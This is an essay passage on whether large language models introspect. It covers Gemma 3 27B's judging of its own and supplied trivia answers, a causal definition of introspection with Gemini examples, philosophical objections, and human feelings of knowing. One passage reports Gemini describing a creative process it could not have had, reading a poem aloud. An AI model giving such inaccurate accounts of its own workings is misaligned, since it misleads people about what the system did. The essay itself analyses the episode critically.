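### Judging answers that the model did not write

The error-detection experiments on Gemma 3 27B include a more direct test of whether the model is judging itself. Kumaran and colleagues took 1,929 of their trivia questions and had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each: a plausible alternative, a related but clearly wrong answer, and an answer from another subject. They asked Gemma whether "the candidate's answer" was correct, so nothing in the prompt suggested Gemma had written it.

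They measured performance with d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Approving 98 percent of right answers and 59 percent of wrong ones gives 2.05 − 0.23, or about 1.8.

| Answer judged | Wrong answers approved (%) | d′ | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59 | 1.78 | – |
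| Plausible alternative | 31 | 2.57 | 0.31 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11 | 3.07 | 0.12 |
| From another subject | 2 | 5.08 | 0.06 |

On the full set of questions, d′ for Gemma's own answers was 1.67. The percentages are safer to compare than d′ because at most 8 percent of the supplied answers were right, which leaves few cases for estimating how often Gemma approves right answers.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Gemma was judging only how hard each question was. The questions were the same in every row, but Gemma's verdicts changed with the answer. Kumaran and colleagues make the same point with probes. The direction that predicted Gemma's verdict was almost at right angles to the direction that predicted how reliably it could answer the question (cosine 0.007), although two such directions can still share information.

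But the experiment supports the other version, in which Gemma judges whether the sentence is true. Gemma could evaluate answers it had not produced. A probe trained on its verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on the related but clearly wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.84, so Gemma seems to evaluate both kinds of answer in at least partly the same way. It may have a general ability to check how well an answer fits a question that it applies to its own answers and others' alike.

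The figures don't show that Gemma is worse at judging itself, because its own mistakes are the wrong answers it found most convincing, while GPT-4o's were not selected in that way. Gemma's own mistakes also come only from questions it got wrong, whereas the supplied answers covered all 1,929 questions, including many that Gemma could answer correctly. When Gemma replaced a supplied answer, its new answer was right at least 83 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced its own mistakes.

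An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose Gemma answers 75 of 100 questions correctly. It rejects 90 percent of wrong answers to those questions and 35 percent of wrong answers to the other 25, whether or not it wrote them. If it were given one wrong answer to each of the 100 questions, it would approve about 24 percent of them. It would approve 65 percent of its own wrong answers, because those are all to the 25 questions it gets wrong.

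Kumaran and colleagues mostly attribute Gemma's leniency towards its own answers to this kind of difficulty, although they also describe it as specific to answers that Gemma generated. To decide between these explanations, researchers could use only the questions that Gemma got wrong and supply other wrong answers to which Gemma assigns the same probability. They could also swap the labels, presenting Gemma's answer as the candidate's and vice versa. In the experiments on advice, a similar label strongly affected how readily Gemma 3 12B kept its first answer.

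In a transformer, the same text always produces the same activations, so an answer the model has just written and an identical one that someone else inserted have the same effect on what follows. The model can still compare the answer with its own preferences, because the activations before the answer reflect what it was likely to say. If "Vienna" appears where the model strongly favoured "Prague", the activations at later positions could reflect the mismatch. That comparison would concern the model's own state, unlike a check of whether the answer fits the question. The experiments with supplied answers do not distinguish between the two, because the answers to which Gemma gave a low probability were usually also wrong.

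### A causal definition of introspection

Some philosophers and researchers think these requirements are too strict. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. They don't require the model to have direct access to the state, and they make no claim about consciousness.

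Two examples from Google's Gemini models illustrate the definition. In one, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no way to read aloud, so the description was probably an imitation of how human writers talk, and it does not count as introspection.

In their other example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains and correctly answered "high". The temperature affected the style, and Gemini inferred the temperature from the style. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They chose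 the examples to clarify the concept and did not measure how often Gemini was right.

Comșa and Shanahan suggest that, on this definition, a model could introspect on its uncertainty by sampling several answers, comparing them and reporting how much they agreed. The system would then be using semantic entropy, which is otherwise a researcher's measurement, although the method would look more like running an experiment on oneself than having a feeling.

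Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that Gemini was only interpreting a text. Suppose a woman reads a paragraph she once wrote and concludes from its muddled sentences that she must have been anxious. She may be right, and her anxiety may have caused the muddle, but anyone else could have drawn the same conclusion. In Zakharova's view, the question "someone is anxious, but is it me?" cannot arise in genuine introspection. It can arise with Gemini's method, which Gemini could apply equally well to another model's sentence.

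This is a good objection to the temperature example, and it is close to the condition of privileged access. It has less force against an evaluation stored in a model's activations, because a user can't read that evaluation from the text. In the test with supplied answers, Gemma can evaluate another writer's answer as doubtful, just as it does its own. This doesn't revive the objection, because whose answer is evaluated is separate from who evaluates it, just as a woman can doubt a friend's answer without wondering whose doubt it is.

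Zakharova also argues that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it, whereas a language model has only a record of the conversation that it rereads at every step. Comșa and Shanahan anticipated this worry and asked the model for the sentence and the report in a single response. Zakharova concedes that a subject might exist for just one step of processing, and does not rest her whole case on persistence. An epistemic feeling can also be brief. She further argues that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so a definition based on monitoring and control is too broad. As with the thermostat, this objection is weaker against an account that also requires a signal to combine with other information and guide a range of decisions.

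### Whether human feelings would pass

Human epistemic feelings only partly meet the condition of privileged access. Koriat's results suggest that an observer with data about other people could use the question alone to predict much of what a person feels. But the observer would miss the effects of that person's own history. In the arithmetic experiments, for example, nothing on the screen showed how often she had already seen a problem.

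People might also fail a version of the gaslight test. In one experiment, rating a word for pleasantness strengthened participants' feeling that they knew the word paired with it. They apparently could not tell that this feeling came from the experimenter's earlier task rather than from their memory of the pair. If confusing the sources of a feeling disqualified it, this feeling of knowing would not count.

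The condition of second-order computation is harder still. Arango-Muñoz, Michaelian and Proust all think that epistemic feelings need not represent mental states as such. If they are right, a person could have a feeling of knowing without satisfying the condition in its strong form, although what she later says or thinks about the feeling might satisfy it. Someone who defines metacognition as Greely does would be less willing to relax the condition. This disagreement also affects how to interpret Singh and colleagues' results. The results count against the claim that the models inspect their own states, but a functional epistemic feeling may not require such inspection.

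Singh and colleagues suggest what would be better evidence of self-monitoring. A signal that represents "my processing has gone wrong" should respond to many kinds of failure, and the rest of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for example to hedge or change course. Researchers should also be able to separate what the signal represents from the cue that triggers it, by finding cases where the cue is present but the failure is not.

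In people, the feeling of knowing often follows its cue in such cases, as it did in the arithmetic experiments. A critic could say that the feeling only detects familiarity. The usual reply is that a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is still a fire alarm, because detecting fires is what it is for and why people act on it. Someone defending a model's signal could make a similar reply, but would have to show that training shaped the signal because it indicated wrong answers, and that the model acts on it for that reason.
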